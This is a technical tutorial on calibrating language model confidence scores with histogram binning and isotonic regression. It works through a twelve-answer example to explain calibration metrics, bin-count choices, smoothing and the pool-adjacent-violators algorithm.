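# Histogram binning and isotonic regression for calibrating language model confidence

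## What does it mean to recalibrate a language model's confidence?

Recalibrating a language model's confidence means converting the confidence score it attaches to an answer into an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. This happens after training and does not change the model. Histogram binning and isotonic regression both learn the conversion from answers already marked right or wrong, without assuming a formula that links score to probability.

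Checking stated probabilities against outcomes began in weather forecasting, long before language models. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated chance. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so the forecaster was slightly too cautious in that range. Language models tend to be overconfident instead. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected confidences for all four options of multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be correct, so the four confidences should total 100%, but on average they totalled more with every method tested.

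### Scores and labels

Each answer a language model gives to a question has a confidence score s between 0 and 1. A grader labels the answer y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. The researcher then estimates P(y = 1 given s), the fraction of all answers with score s that are correct, using a calibration set of n labelled answers kept apart from the training data and the final test data. The fitted map from score to probability is called the calibrator.

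This target is an average over answers with the same score, so two such answers get the same probability even if one question is trivial and the other is hopeless. The target is also simple because, although a language model can produce an unlimited variety of answers, it concerns only whether the one given is right. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses the same reduction for image classifiers with many classes. It keeps only the top prediction and its probability, then labels the prediction right or wrong, which leaves a yes-or-no problem.

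A calibrator learns whatever definition of "correct" its labels use, so the labels deserve some suspicion. For mathematics, a program can compare the final number with a reference, but for free text, graders often score an answer's similarity to a reference and count it as correct if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied that threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A measure based on the likelihood of the generated text looked worse than the other measures at thresholds below 0.2 but better than all of them above 0.8.

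Confidence scores are mostly of three kinds:

- A token probability score averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer as it generated them.
- A stated percentage is the number the model writes when the prompt asks how confident it is.
- Agreement among samples is the share of repeated attempts at the same question that fall in the most common answer, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, call self-consistency.

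A confidence score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily the probability that the answer is right. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) point out in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that answer tokens can be very likely given a wrong chain of reasoning. For example, once a model has made an arithmetic mistake, the wrong total follows almost automatically.

Models also use very few distinct values when they state their confidence as a percentage. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 distinct values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. This repetition limits how finely any calibrator can separate the answers.

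### Twelve labelled answers

The following invented calibration set illustrates the definitions. Its twelve answers are listed from the lowest score to the highest, in three groups of four.

| Confidence scores | Correctness labels | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6525 | 0.25 | 0.4025 |
| 0.80, 0.83, 0.88, 0.90 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8525 | 0.75 | 0.1025 |
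| 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9600 | 0.75 | 0.2100 |

The mean confidence is 0.82 and the accuracy is 7/12, or 0.58, so the scores are far too high, and acting on them can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that releasing a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4 and withholding a right one carries a penalty of 1. Releasing an answer then has the lower expected penalty when its probability of being correct exceeds 0.8, a threshold that Silva Filho and colleagues derive for the same ratio of penalties. A user who trusts the scores releases the eight answers at 0.80 or above. Two of those are wrong (a penalty of 8) and one of the withheld answers is right (a penalty of 1), for a total of 9. Withholding all twelve would have given a total of 7.

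Probabilities are calibrated when, for every p, a fraction p of the answers given probability p are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. With finite data, we can't check this condition separately for every value of p. Each score in the table occurs only once, so the observed accuracy is 0 at 0.93 and 1 at 0.95, and neither figure means much.

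The usual remedy is to pool neighbouring scores into groups, or bins, and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, estimated as

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where the sum runs over the bins and n_b is the number of answers in bin b. For the table it is (0.4025 + 0.1025 + 0.2100) / 3 = 0.24. Every gap here is in the direction of overconfidence, so the ECE equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy.

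The ECE estimate depends on how the answers are binned. Splitting the same twelve answers into six groups of two gives an ECE of 0.28, while twelve groups of one give 0.39, most of which is noise from single labels. Published values are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Dai and Wang used 10 by default. Larger test sets reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

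Kumar and colleagues distinguish these bins from the bins of histogram binning. Grouping 0.70 with 0.74 to compute the ECE leaves the probabilities that users see unchanged, whereas histogram binning gives all the answers in a bin the same probability. The ECE's bins are harmless when a calibrator has only a few outputs and each gets its own bin. For calibrators with a continuous range of outputs, they tend to understate the error, because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin.

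### Calibrated and useless

A calibrator can have a low ECE without helping a user decide which answers to trust. For example, a calibrator that ignores the score and assigns 7/12 to every answer has an ECE of exactly zero on these twelve answers, because seven of them are correct, but it gives the user no way to tell the answers apart. Kumar and colleagues describe a collection of pictures, half dogs and half cats, and note that a model that outputs 0.5 for each picture is calibrated "but not very useful".

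Something similar happens with real scores. Ma and colleagues averaged the answer-token probabilities of Qwen3-8B-Thinking on three sets of mathematical questions. The ECE was 0.028 where the model was right 97.2% of the time, 0.042 at 95.8%, and 0.190 at 81.0%. In each case the ECE equals the error rate to three decimals, as it would if the score were always close to 1. The low ECE of 0.028 reflects an accurate model more than an informative score.

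The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the mean squared gap between stated probability and correctness label, so lower is better. A wrong answer at 0.93 adds 0.93² = 0.865 to the sum, and a right answer at 0.99 adds 0.0001. The twelve raw scores have a Brier score of 0.259, which is worse than the 7/12 × 5/12 = 0.243 obtained by giving every answer a confidence of 7/12, the fraction that are correct. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats the score of this constant average as the benchmark that a useful forecast should beat, and the raw scores do not beat it. They carry some information about which answers are right, but their poor calibration outweighs it.

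The Brier score splits in a way that shows these two effects separately. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation for forecasts that take finitely many values. Consider the answers that receive probability p, and let q be the fraction of them that is correct. Their average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error, which is zero when p equals q. The second term depends only on the mix of right and wrong answers in the group. It is zero if all the answers are right or all are wrong, and largest when half are right. Averaging the sum of the two terms over the groups, weighted by group size, gives the overall Brier score.

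Replacing each score in the example with its group's mean confidence gives a calibration term of 0.072 and a mixing term of 0.1875. Their total is 0.260, which differs slightly from 0.259 because of the replacement. *Calibeating (2022)* describes the mixing term as the lowest Brier score achievable by relabelling the bins. So with these three groups, no choice of output numbers can bring the score on these answers below 0.1875. A lower score requires groups that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

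Let ȳ be the overall accuracy. The mixing term, the average of q(1 − q), equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance of q across groups, which here is 0.243 − 0.056. That variance is a natural measure of sharpness, meaning how far the outputs of a calibrated map separate likely-right from likely-wrong answers instead of staying near the average accuracy. The constant forecast has a sharpness of zero. The literature uses the word inconsistently. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), following the meteorologist Sanders, uses "sharpness" for the mixing term, which is smaller for better forecasts. Silva Filho and colleagues call the mixing term refinement loss.

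A calibrator can remove the calibration term, but it cannot add information that the confidence score lacks. It can also lose information by giving the same output to answers with different scores.

The last measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, 7 correct and 5 wrong answers make 35 pairs, and the correct answer has the higher score in 27 of them, so the AUROC is 27/35 = 0.77, against 0.5 for the constant forecast. As Sarfati and colleagues note, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing map therefore leaves it at 0.77, however much the ECE changes, but a map with flat stretches can change it by creating ties.

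### Maps with a formula and maps without

The commonest calibrators are parametric maps, which have a fixed formula and a few fitted numbers. They work on the logit, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) to turn the result back into a probability, the two standard formulas for a single score are

temperature scaling: σ(z / T)

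Platt scaling: σ(a·z + b).

Temperature scaling fits one number, T, and Platt scaling fits two, a and b. Both methods usually choose these values by minimizing log-loss on the calibration set, a penalty that grows without limit as the confidence assigned to a wrong label approaches 1. When the model gives a probability for each of many options, temperature scaling divides all their logits by T before they are converted to probabilities.

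A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. At T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.55 becomes 0.53. Ma and colleagues fitted temperatures to the answer-token scores of five open models on three datasets. The fitted temperatures were all between 1.67 and 4.48, which means the models' scores were too confident on every dataset.

Temperature scaling can pull a single score towards 0.5 but never past it. The scores of the twelve answers all exceed 0.5, so no temperature can bring the lowest four close to their accuracy of 0.25. Platt scaling can, through b, but its two parameters only allow an S-shaped curve. Silva Filho and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to an overconfident synthetic classifier and found that it helped little. This was partly because it was given probabilities directly, and they recommend first applying a transformation such as the logit. Even then, a formula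 that cannot represent the true relation between score and accuracy will not fit it, however many labelled answers are available.

A non-parametric calibrator does not have this limit. Its shape can follow the data, flat in one range and steep in another, and can become more detailed as the calibration set grows. However, each part of the map is estimated from fewer answers. Platt scaling uses all twelve labels to set two numbers, while a calibrator that gave each group in the table its own accuracy would set three numbers from four labels each. If the grader had marked one more answer in the lowest group as correct, that group's output would jump from 0.25 to 0.50.

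## How does histogram binning work, and how many bins should it have?

Histogram binning replaces a confidence score with the accuracy of the answers in the calibration set that had similar scores. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) introduced it in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats its inputs as independent within each class. Naive Bayes scores usually rank cases roughly correctly but lie too close to 0 or 1, much like the scores of an overconfident language model.

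The method has four steps:

1. Sort the n calibration answers by confidence score.
2. Cut the sorted list into B bins of equal size, or as near to equal as n allows, and record the scores at the cuts.
3. Compute the fraction of correct answers in each bin.
4. Give every new answer the fraction belonging to the bin that contains its score.

Histogram binning uses the scores only to sort answers into bins, then computes its outputs from the correctness labels alone. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as taking logits, therefore leaves the outputs unchanged.

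With B = 3, the twelve answers fall into the three groups of four already tabulated. If each bin includes its upper boundary, scores up to 0.74 become 0.25, scores above 0.74 and up to 0.90 become 0.75, and scores above 0.90 also become 0.75. The Brier score on these answers drops from 0.259 to 0.1875, and only the mixing term remains. A user who releases only answers scored above 0.8 now withholds all twelve, which lowers the penalty from 9 to 7. Both improvements overstate how well the method works, because the same labels are used to set the outputs and to evaluate them.

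Zadrozny and Elkan ran a fairer test. They trained on records of 95,412 past donors to a charity, about 5% of whom gave again, and tested on another 96,367. The raw naive Bayes scores had a Brier score of 0.0506, worse than the 0.0480 from predicting the average rate for everybody. Ten bins lowered the Brier score to 0.0476. (The paper's own figures are twice these because it adds up the errors for both classes.) The gain over the constant prediction was small, but it mattered for decisions. In a simulated mailing to everyone whose expected donation exceeded the 68-cent cost of asking, using the binned probabilities produced a profit of $14,642, against $9,531 for the raw scores and $10,560 for mailing everybody.

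### Equal widths or equal numbers

The bins above are uniform-mass bins, meaning that each holds the same number of calibration answers. The alternative is to divide the scale from 0 to 1 into B intervals of equal width, whatever the scores look like. Ten equal-width bins, each including its lower boundary, do this to the twelve answers:

| Score interval | Answers | Correct | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
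| 0 to 0.5 (five bins) | 0 | – | undefined |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

Half the bins are empty, while the top one holds five of the twelve answers. A new answer with a score of 0.62 would get probability 1 based on a single label. Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021), in *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, describe the same problem for models that label the words of a sentence. These models' scores cluster near the ends of the scale, so equal-width bins in the middle hold very few items and give noisy estimates.

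An average over test cases can hide errors in sparse bins. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, compared several calibrators on credit-default data. Equal-width binning did well when they counted how many test cases had outputs close to the true rate, since most cases fall in the crowded bins. It failed when they required every bin to be accurate at once. Unusual scores fall in the sparse bins, so a user who cares about those scores needs those bins to be accurate.

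The drawback of uniform-mass bins is that they become very wide where scores are rare. The lowest of the three bins runs from 0 to 0.74, so a new answer with a score of 0.10 gets a calibrated confidence of 0.25, even though no calibration answer scored below 0.55. The output doesn't show that this value is an extrapolation.

Equal-mass bins also stop having equal mass when scores repeat. More than two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated percentages were 100. If we sort the percentages and cut the list into ten equal parts, the last six cuts fall at 100. Answers with the same score have to share a bin, so one bin holds about 70% of the answers, three hold 10% each, and the other six are empty. Breaking the ties at random would fill the empty bins, but any differences between their outputs would be noise.

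### Noise against blurring

Suppose that a bin's true accuracy is p, meaning the fraction correct among all the answers the model would ever give with scores in that range. Each label in the bin is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n/B independent labels has a variance B/n times as large, so the bin's output has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)B / n).

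The standard error of a bin's estimated accuracy is 0.22 for four answers with p = 0.75, and 0.043 for 100 answers with the same p. With the same labelled data, doubling the number of bins multiplies the standard error by about 1.4. Halving the standard error without changing the number of bins takes four times as many labelled answers.

Six uniform-mass bins put two of the twelve answers in each bin and give outputs of 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. An answer with a score of 0.89 gets a probability of 1, but an answer with a score of 0.94 gets 0.5, and probably neither number reflects the model's true accuracy. With only two labels, a bin whose true accuracy is 0.5 would output 0 or 1 half the time.

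The Brier score on the calibration set does not reveal this problem. It falls from 0.1875 with three bins to 0.125 with six and to 0 with twelve, where the calibrator has memorized the labels. The penalty also falls, to 3 with six bins. To compare values of B, a researcher has to fit the bins on some of the labelled answers and compute the Brier score on others.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides differences in accuracy between answers in the same bin. If answers at 0.75 confidence are right 60% of the time and answers at 0.90 are right 80% of the time, a bin containing equal numbers of both will output about 0.70 for each. More labeled data reduces the noise in a bin of fixed width, but separating these two groups requires narrower bins.

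One common rule of thumb fixes the number of answers per bin. Kranzlein and colleagues cite advice from Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) to put 200 answers in each bin, which gives a standard error of 0.031 at an accuracy of 0.75. This is a sensible minimum, but if it is used to choose the number of bins, B, more data adds bins without making the estimate in each bin less noisy. With 100,000 labelled answers, it would produce 500 bins.

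### The cube-root rule

Measuring the noise and the blurring in the same units gives a better rule. Let r(s) be the true probability that an answer with score s is correct. Within a bin, r(s) varies around its average p, and the calibrator outputs an estimate p̂ of that average. The mean squared distance between the output and r(s) over the answers in the bin is

(p̂ − p)² + variance of r(s) within the bin.

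The cross term is zero because the deviations of r(s) from p average to zero. The expected value of the first term is the squared standard error, p(1 − p)B/n, and the second term is the blurring. Their sum, averaged over all bins, is also the amount by which the calibrator's Brier score on new answers exceeds that of a calibrator that outputs r(s) exactly. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) call the two parts calibration risk and sharpness risk in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*.

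Take a simple case in which r(s) rises evenly from 0 for the lowest-scoring answers to 1 for the highest. Each uniform-mass bin then covers a stretch of r(s) of length 1/B, and values spread evenly over that stretch have a variance of 1/(12B²). The average of p(1 − p) over the bins is about 1/6. The total error is therefore roughly

B/(6n) + 1/(12B²).

The first term grows with the number of bins, B, and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives 1/(6n) = 1/(6B³), so the best B is the cube root of n, the number of labelled answers. With 1,000 answers, the best choice is ten bins, which gives an error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0042 for five bins and 0.0035 for twenty. With 8,000 answers, the best choice is twenty bins, and the error is a quarter as large as with 1,000. Both kinds of error fall because there are more bins and each holds 400 answers instead of 100.

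B should grow with the cube root of the number of answers, but it also depends on how much accuracy varies with the score. If r(s) rises only from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging within a bin hides less variation, and the same calculation gives about five bins for 1,000 answers instead of ten. For twelve answers the cube root is 2.3, so even the three bins in the example are more than the data can support.

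Sun and colleagues prove the rule for a much wider class of cases. They assume that scores are continuous (so that ties don't occur), that r(s) never falls as the score rises, and that r(s) is smooth in the following sense. For some constant K and any two scores s₁ < s₂,

r(s₂) − r(s₁) ≤ K × (fraction of answers scoring between s₁ and s₂).

A bin that holds a fraction 1/B of the answers can then cover a range of r(s) no longer than K/B, so the variance of r(s) within the bin shrinks as 1/B². In practice the cuts come from a sample, so a bin's share of future answers is not exactly 1/B, but with high probability every share lies between half and twice that. This gives a bound of 8K²/B² on the sharpness risk. The bound on the calibration risk is of order B log B / n, where the logarithm comes from controlling all the bins at once. Ignoring logarithms, the sum of the two bounds is smallest when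 B grows as n^(1/3), and it then shrinks as n^(−2/3).

The smoothness condition is the one most likely to fail. K becomes large when accuracy changes quickly over a range of scores that the model rarely uses, and Sun and colleagues note that this can happen when a model is badly miscalibrated. A language model that nearly always reports either 60 or 95 might be an example, if most of the change in accuracy lies between those two values. Without the condition, Sun and colleagues can only bound the sharpness risk by 2/B. Balancing that bound against B/n gives a B that grows as the square root of n. More bins are therefore better if accuracy might jump suddenly, because a jump does harm only in the bin it falls in, and a narrower bin contains fewer answers.

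The theorem is more useful as a guide to scaling than as a guarantee for a particular dataset. It applies only when n exceeds a constant times B log(2B/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The paper gives 2,420 as a constant that works in the proof. For ten bins and δ = 0.1, this requires about 128,000 labelled answers, far more than most researchers have.

The rule seems to hold well before that point. Sun and colleagues simulated an underconfident classifier with between 100 and 10 million calibration examples. The calibration risk grew as B^0.93 and fell as n^(−0.97), close to the predicted B/n, while the sharpness risk fell as B^(−1.75), slightly slower than predicted. The best number of bins followed the cube root of n. The error also changed little near its minimum, so using eight or twelve bins when ten is best adds almost no error. This is helpful because K is unknown in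 practice.

Another heuristic, which Sun and colleagues attribute to Roelofs and co-authors, is to use the largest B for which the outputs never fall as the score rises. For the twelve answers, this gives four bins with outputs of 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The top output means complete certainty, but it is based on only three labels. Gupta and Ramdas instead choose B from a guaranteed bound on the error, and Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, average over many binnings.

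### Empty bins, small bins and certainty

An empty bin has no accuracy to output. Empty bins usually result from equal widths or tied scores, since uniform-mass bins are never empty when scores are continuous. The simplest remedy is to merge an empty bin with a neighbour. A researcher can also merge bins that have very few answers, until every bin reaches some minimum size. Zadrozny and Elkan did something similar for decision trees, which sort cases into ever smaller groups. When a group had fewer than 200 training examples, they used the estimate from the larger group that contained it.

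Bins in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, need more care. If a model's true accuracy in some range is 0.9, a bin of 20 answers has a 12% chance of containing no mistakes, in which case the calibrator will output 1. The standard error formula doesn't help here, because substituting the observed accuracy of 1 for p gives a standard error of zero. A wrong test answer that falls in such a bin gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and makes the average log-loss over the whole test set infinite.

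Smoothing the counts prevents this. If k of the n_b answers in a bin are correct, the Laplace correction outputs

(k + 1) / (n_b + 2),

as if the bin held one more right answer and one more wrong one. The 20 correct answers then give 0.95 instead of 1. In the six-bin example, the outputs of 0 and 1 become 0.25 and 0.75, and the outputs of 0.5 stay where they are. Platt scaling has a similar correction. As *Probability Calibration Trees* explains, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets, which for seven right and five wrong answers would be 8/9 and 1/7.

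The Laplace correction pulls every bin towards one half, which makes little sense for a model that is right 95% of the time. Zadrozny and Elkan prefer to pull towards the overall accuracy ȳ, using

(k + mȳ) / (n_b + m),

where m is the number of imaginary answers added to the bin. An empty bin then gets ȳ, which is a reasonable default. With m = 2 and ȳ = 7/12, the six bins output 0.54, 0.29, 0.54, 0.79, 0.54 and 0.79. These are less extreme but still out of order, since smoothing treats each bin separately and ignores its neighbours.

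Zadrozny and Elkan suggest choosing m so that mȳ is about 10, and found that the exact value hardly mattered on their donor data. With ȳ = 7/12, this means adding 17 imaginary answers to each bin, which narrows the six outputs to between 0.52 and 0.63. That much smoothing is probably right for bins with only two labels. But the same m would also move a bin with 95 correct answers out of 100 from 0.95 to 0.90, a change of more than twice its standard error of 0.022. For bins of that size, m = 2 is safer because it removes outputs of exactly 0 and 1 and changes little else.

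## How does isotonic regression let the data choose the bins?

Isotonic regression finds the calibrator that best fits the calibration set among all those whose output never falls as the confidence score rises. Like histogram binning, it gives every answer in a bin the accuracy of that bin. However, the correctness labels, rather than the researcher, determine the number of bins and where they begin and end.

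Number the answers so that s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, with labels y₁, …, yₙ. Isotonic regression chooses the outputs g₁, …, gₙ that minimize

Σ (y_i − g_i)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ gₙ.

Dividing this sum by n gives the Brier score on the calibration set, so no other non-decreasing map has a lower Brier score on those answers. Because leaving the scores unchanged is also a non-decreasing map, isotonic regression never gives a higher Brier score than the raw scores on the data used to fit it, as Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*.

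Isotonic regression dates from the 1950s. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, wanted to estimate several probabilities whose order they already knew, a problem that comes up when testing a drug at different doses. Several other statisticians independently reached similar results that decade, according to *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel, 2019). Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel trace the method's use for calibration to a second paper by Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), which recalibrated naive Bayes, decision trees and support vector machines.

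### Merging neighbours that are out of order

Ayer and her co-authors also gave the algorithm that solves the problem, now called pool adjacent violators (PAV). It starts with each answer in its own group, so the twelve outputs are the labels: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Whenever a group has a higher accuracy than the next group up, PAV merges the two and sets the merged group's output to its overall accuracy. It stops when no such pair remains.

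| Step | Groups merged | Accuracies before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 and 0.70 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.62–0.70 and 0.74 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.80 and 0.83 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.90 and 0.93 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.88 and 0.90–0.93 | 1 and 1/2 | 2/3 |

Steps 2 and 5 are needed because the previous merge put the new group out of order with a neighbour. The three answers at the top all have an accuracy of 1 already, so they share an output without any merging. The result is a calibrator with five blocks:

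| Scores in the block | Answers | Correct | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62, 0.70, 0.74 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.80, 0.83 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.88, 0.90, 0.93 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Isotonic regression has a Brier score of 0.153 on these answers, compared with 0.259 for the raw scores and 0.1875 for three uniform-mass bins. Six uniform-mass bins reached 0.125, but only with outputs that fall at two points as the raw score rises.

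To see why merging is right, suppose that a group with accuracy a lies just below a group with accuracy b, and a > b. Let their outputs be u and v, with u ≤ v. If u < v, then u is below a, v is above b, or both. Raising u towards a reduces the squared error in the first case, and lowering v towards b reduces it in the second. Neither move breaks the order before u and v meet, so the error keeps falling until they do. The two groups must therefore share an output, and the best shared output is their combined accuracy.

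The order of the merges doesn't affect the result (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007, *PAV and the ROC convex hull*). Once the answers are sorted, an efficient version takes time proportional to n, so even a very large calibration set is easy to handle.

### A formula for each output

The same kind of argument shows why each block's output is its accuracy. The block below has a lower output and the block above has a higher one, so we can move a block's output slightly up or down without breaking the order. The squared error within the block is smallest when the output equals the average label, so if it were anything else, a small move towards that average would improve the fit. Since every label is 0 or 1, the average label is the fraction correct.

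There is also a formula that gives each output directly. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of answers i to j in the sorted list. The output for answer k is

g_k = min over j ≥ k of [ max over i ≤ k of A(i, j) ].

In words, the output for answer k depends on the runs of consecutive answers that include k. For each possible right-hand end, the formula finds the highest accuracy over all left-hand ends, and the output is the lowest of these values. For the answer at 0.62 (k = 2), the highest accuracy is 1 for runs that end at 0.62, 1/2 for runs that end at 0.70, 1/3 for runs that end at 0.74, and at least 0.4 for every end further to the right. The output is therefore 1/3, the same value that PAV gives. Jordan and colleagues also give a version with the minimum and maximum in the opposite order, which produces the same outputs.

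This is easier to see on a graph that plots the number of correct answers among the k lowest scores against k, starting from zero. In the example, the heights are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The highest curve that stays on or below these points and never becomes less steep has corners at k = 1, 4, 6 and 9, and its five pieces have slopes of 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2024) describes PAV as a way of building this curve step by step.

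Isotonic regression's outputs minimize log-loss as well as squared error, because they are also the maximum likelihood estimates, which Ayer and her co-authors derived. Jordan and colleagues explain that the fit is the same for every loss whose expected value is lowest when the output is the true probability. Platt scaling lacks this property. If its S-shaped curve cannot match the data exactly, minimizing the Brier score generally gives a different a and b from minimizing log-loss, so a researcher has to choose which loss to minimize.

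The choice does matter for losses outside this family. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2021), in *Optimally Efficient Sequential Calibration of Binary Classifiers to Minimize Classification Error*, minimize the absolute gap between output and label instead, and prove that a map that outputs only 0 and 1 is then optimal. For the twelve answers, one such map outputs 0 for scores up to 0.74 and 1 for scores of 0.80 and above. It sorts answers into right and wrong, but its outputs are useless as probabilities.

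### What stops it from memorizing the labels

In histogram binning, the researcher prevents memorization of the labels by choosing fewer bins. Isotonic regression has no such setting, so only the requirement g₁ ≤ … ≤ gₙ prevents memorization. Without it, the best outputs would be the labels themselves.

How much it prevents depends on how well the scores rank the answers. If all five wrong answers in the example had scored below all seven right ones, PAV would have had nothing to merge, and it would have output 0 for the wrong answers and 1 for the right ones. If all the right answers had scored below all the wrong ones, PAV would have merged everything into one block with an output of 7/12. Gokcesu and Gokcesu note that, in general, blocks are larger where the scores rank answers worse.

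Where neighbouring labels are badly out of order, the score probably contains little information at that scale, so pooling loses little. But a short run of labels can be in order by luck, and PAV treats that run the same as a real trend. The standard error formula for histogram binning doesn't apply here. Uniform-mass bins depend only on the scores, so the labels in a bin are a fair sample of that range, but PAV uses the labels to place the edges. In the example, the top block stops at 0.95 because the answer at 0.93 is wrong, which makes the block's accuracy look better than it probably is.

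With enough data, the restraint seems to work well. Berta and colleagues trained a classifier on two classes of a forest-cover dataset, then calibrated it with two methods. One repeatedly halved the score range into finer bins, without requiring the outputs to rise. The other added the bins of isotonic regression one at a time. As the halved bins became finer, log-loss kept falling on the calibration set but rose on the test set. Isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where its test loss was lowest, and it reached a lower test loss than halving did, with fewer bins. The experiment used only one dataset and a simple classifier, so I would not read too much into the exact stopping point.

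*Getting More Out of Small Data Sets* warns that isotonic regression might overfit small calibration sets, and the twelve answers show how. If the grader had marked the answer at 0.99 wrong, the top block's average would have dropped from 1 to 2/3 and the block would have merged with the one below it, giving all six answers from 0.88 upwards an output of 2/3. If the grader had also marked the answer at 0.97 wrong, all eight answers from 0.80 upwards would have received 1/2.

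### When higher scores are not better

Isotonic regression assumes that answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be right as answers with lower scores. This assumption can fail for a language model, most damagingly at the top of the scale. For example, a model might repeat a popular misconception with near certainty while expressing some doubt about questions it usually gets right.

Suppose 100 calibration answers with scores near 0.90 are right 90% of the time, and another 100 with scores near 0.99 are right only 50% of the time. Isotonic regression cannot give the second group a lower output than the first, so it merges most of the 200 answers into one bin with an output of about 0.70. A user who releases only answers above 0.8 then withholds nearly all of the first group, while a user with a threshold of 0.6 releases nearly all of the second. More labelled answers don't help,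 because the error comes from assuming that accuracy never falls as the score rises.

Histogram binning would show the problem. With 100 answers per bin, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50 have standard errors of 0.03 and 0.05, so the drop between them is far too large to be noise. Plotting the accuracies of a few uniform-mass bins is therefore a useful check before fitting isotonic regression. A large dip in bins with many answers means that the score needs fixing or that a different calibrator is needed. Noise produces small dips even when accuracy truly rises with the score, so they are no cause for concern. A compromise is to penalize decreases instead of forbidding them. *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (Naeini and Cooper, 2017) averages over fits of this kind.

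### The link to the ROC curve

PAV can also be interpreted in terms of ranking. As a user lowers the threshold for releasing answers, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the fraction of all right answers that have been released against the fraction of all wrong answers that have been released. With seven right answers and five wrong ones, each right answer moves the curve up by 1/7 and each wrong one moves it right by 1/5. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.77 for the raw scores.

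The curve for the twelve answers has dents. Starting from the top score, it goes up three times, right once for the wrong answer at 0.93, then up twice. A straight line from the point just before 0.93 to the point just after 0.88 lies above this dent. Filling in every dent this way gives the convex hull of the curve.

Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil prove that the hull is the ROC curve of the scores after isotonic regression. A dent occurs where a group of answers has a higher proportion of right answers than the group above it, which is also where PAV merges the two groups. Each segment's slope also determines the output probability. The segment for the scores 0.88, 0.90 and 0.93 rises by 2/7 and moves right by 1/5, so its slope is 10/7. Multiplying by 7/5, the ratio of right to wrong answers in the whole set, gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3.

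The AUROC on the calibration set rises as a result. Within each merged block of the example, every right answer had scored below every wrong one, so each pair of a right and a wrong answer counted as 0. Merging turns these pairs into ties, which count as 1/2 each. The block with output 1/3 has two such pairs, the block with output 1/2 has one, and the block with output 2/3 has two. The total rises by 2.5, from 27 to 29.5 out of 35, and the AUROC becomes 0.84.

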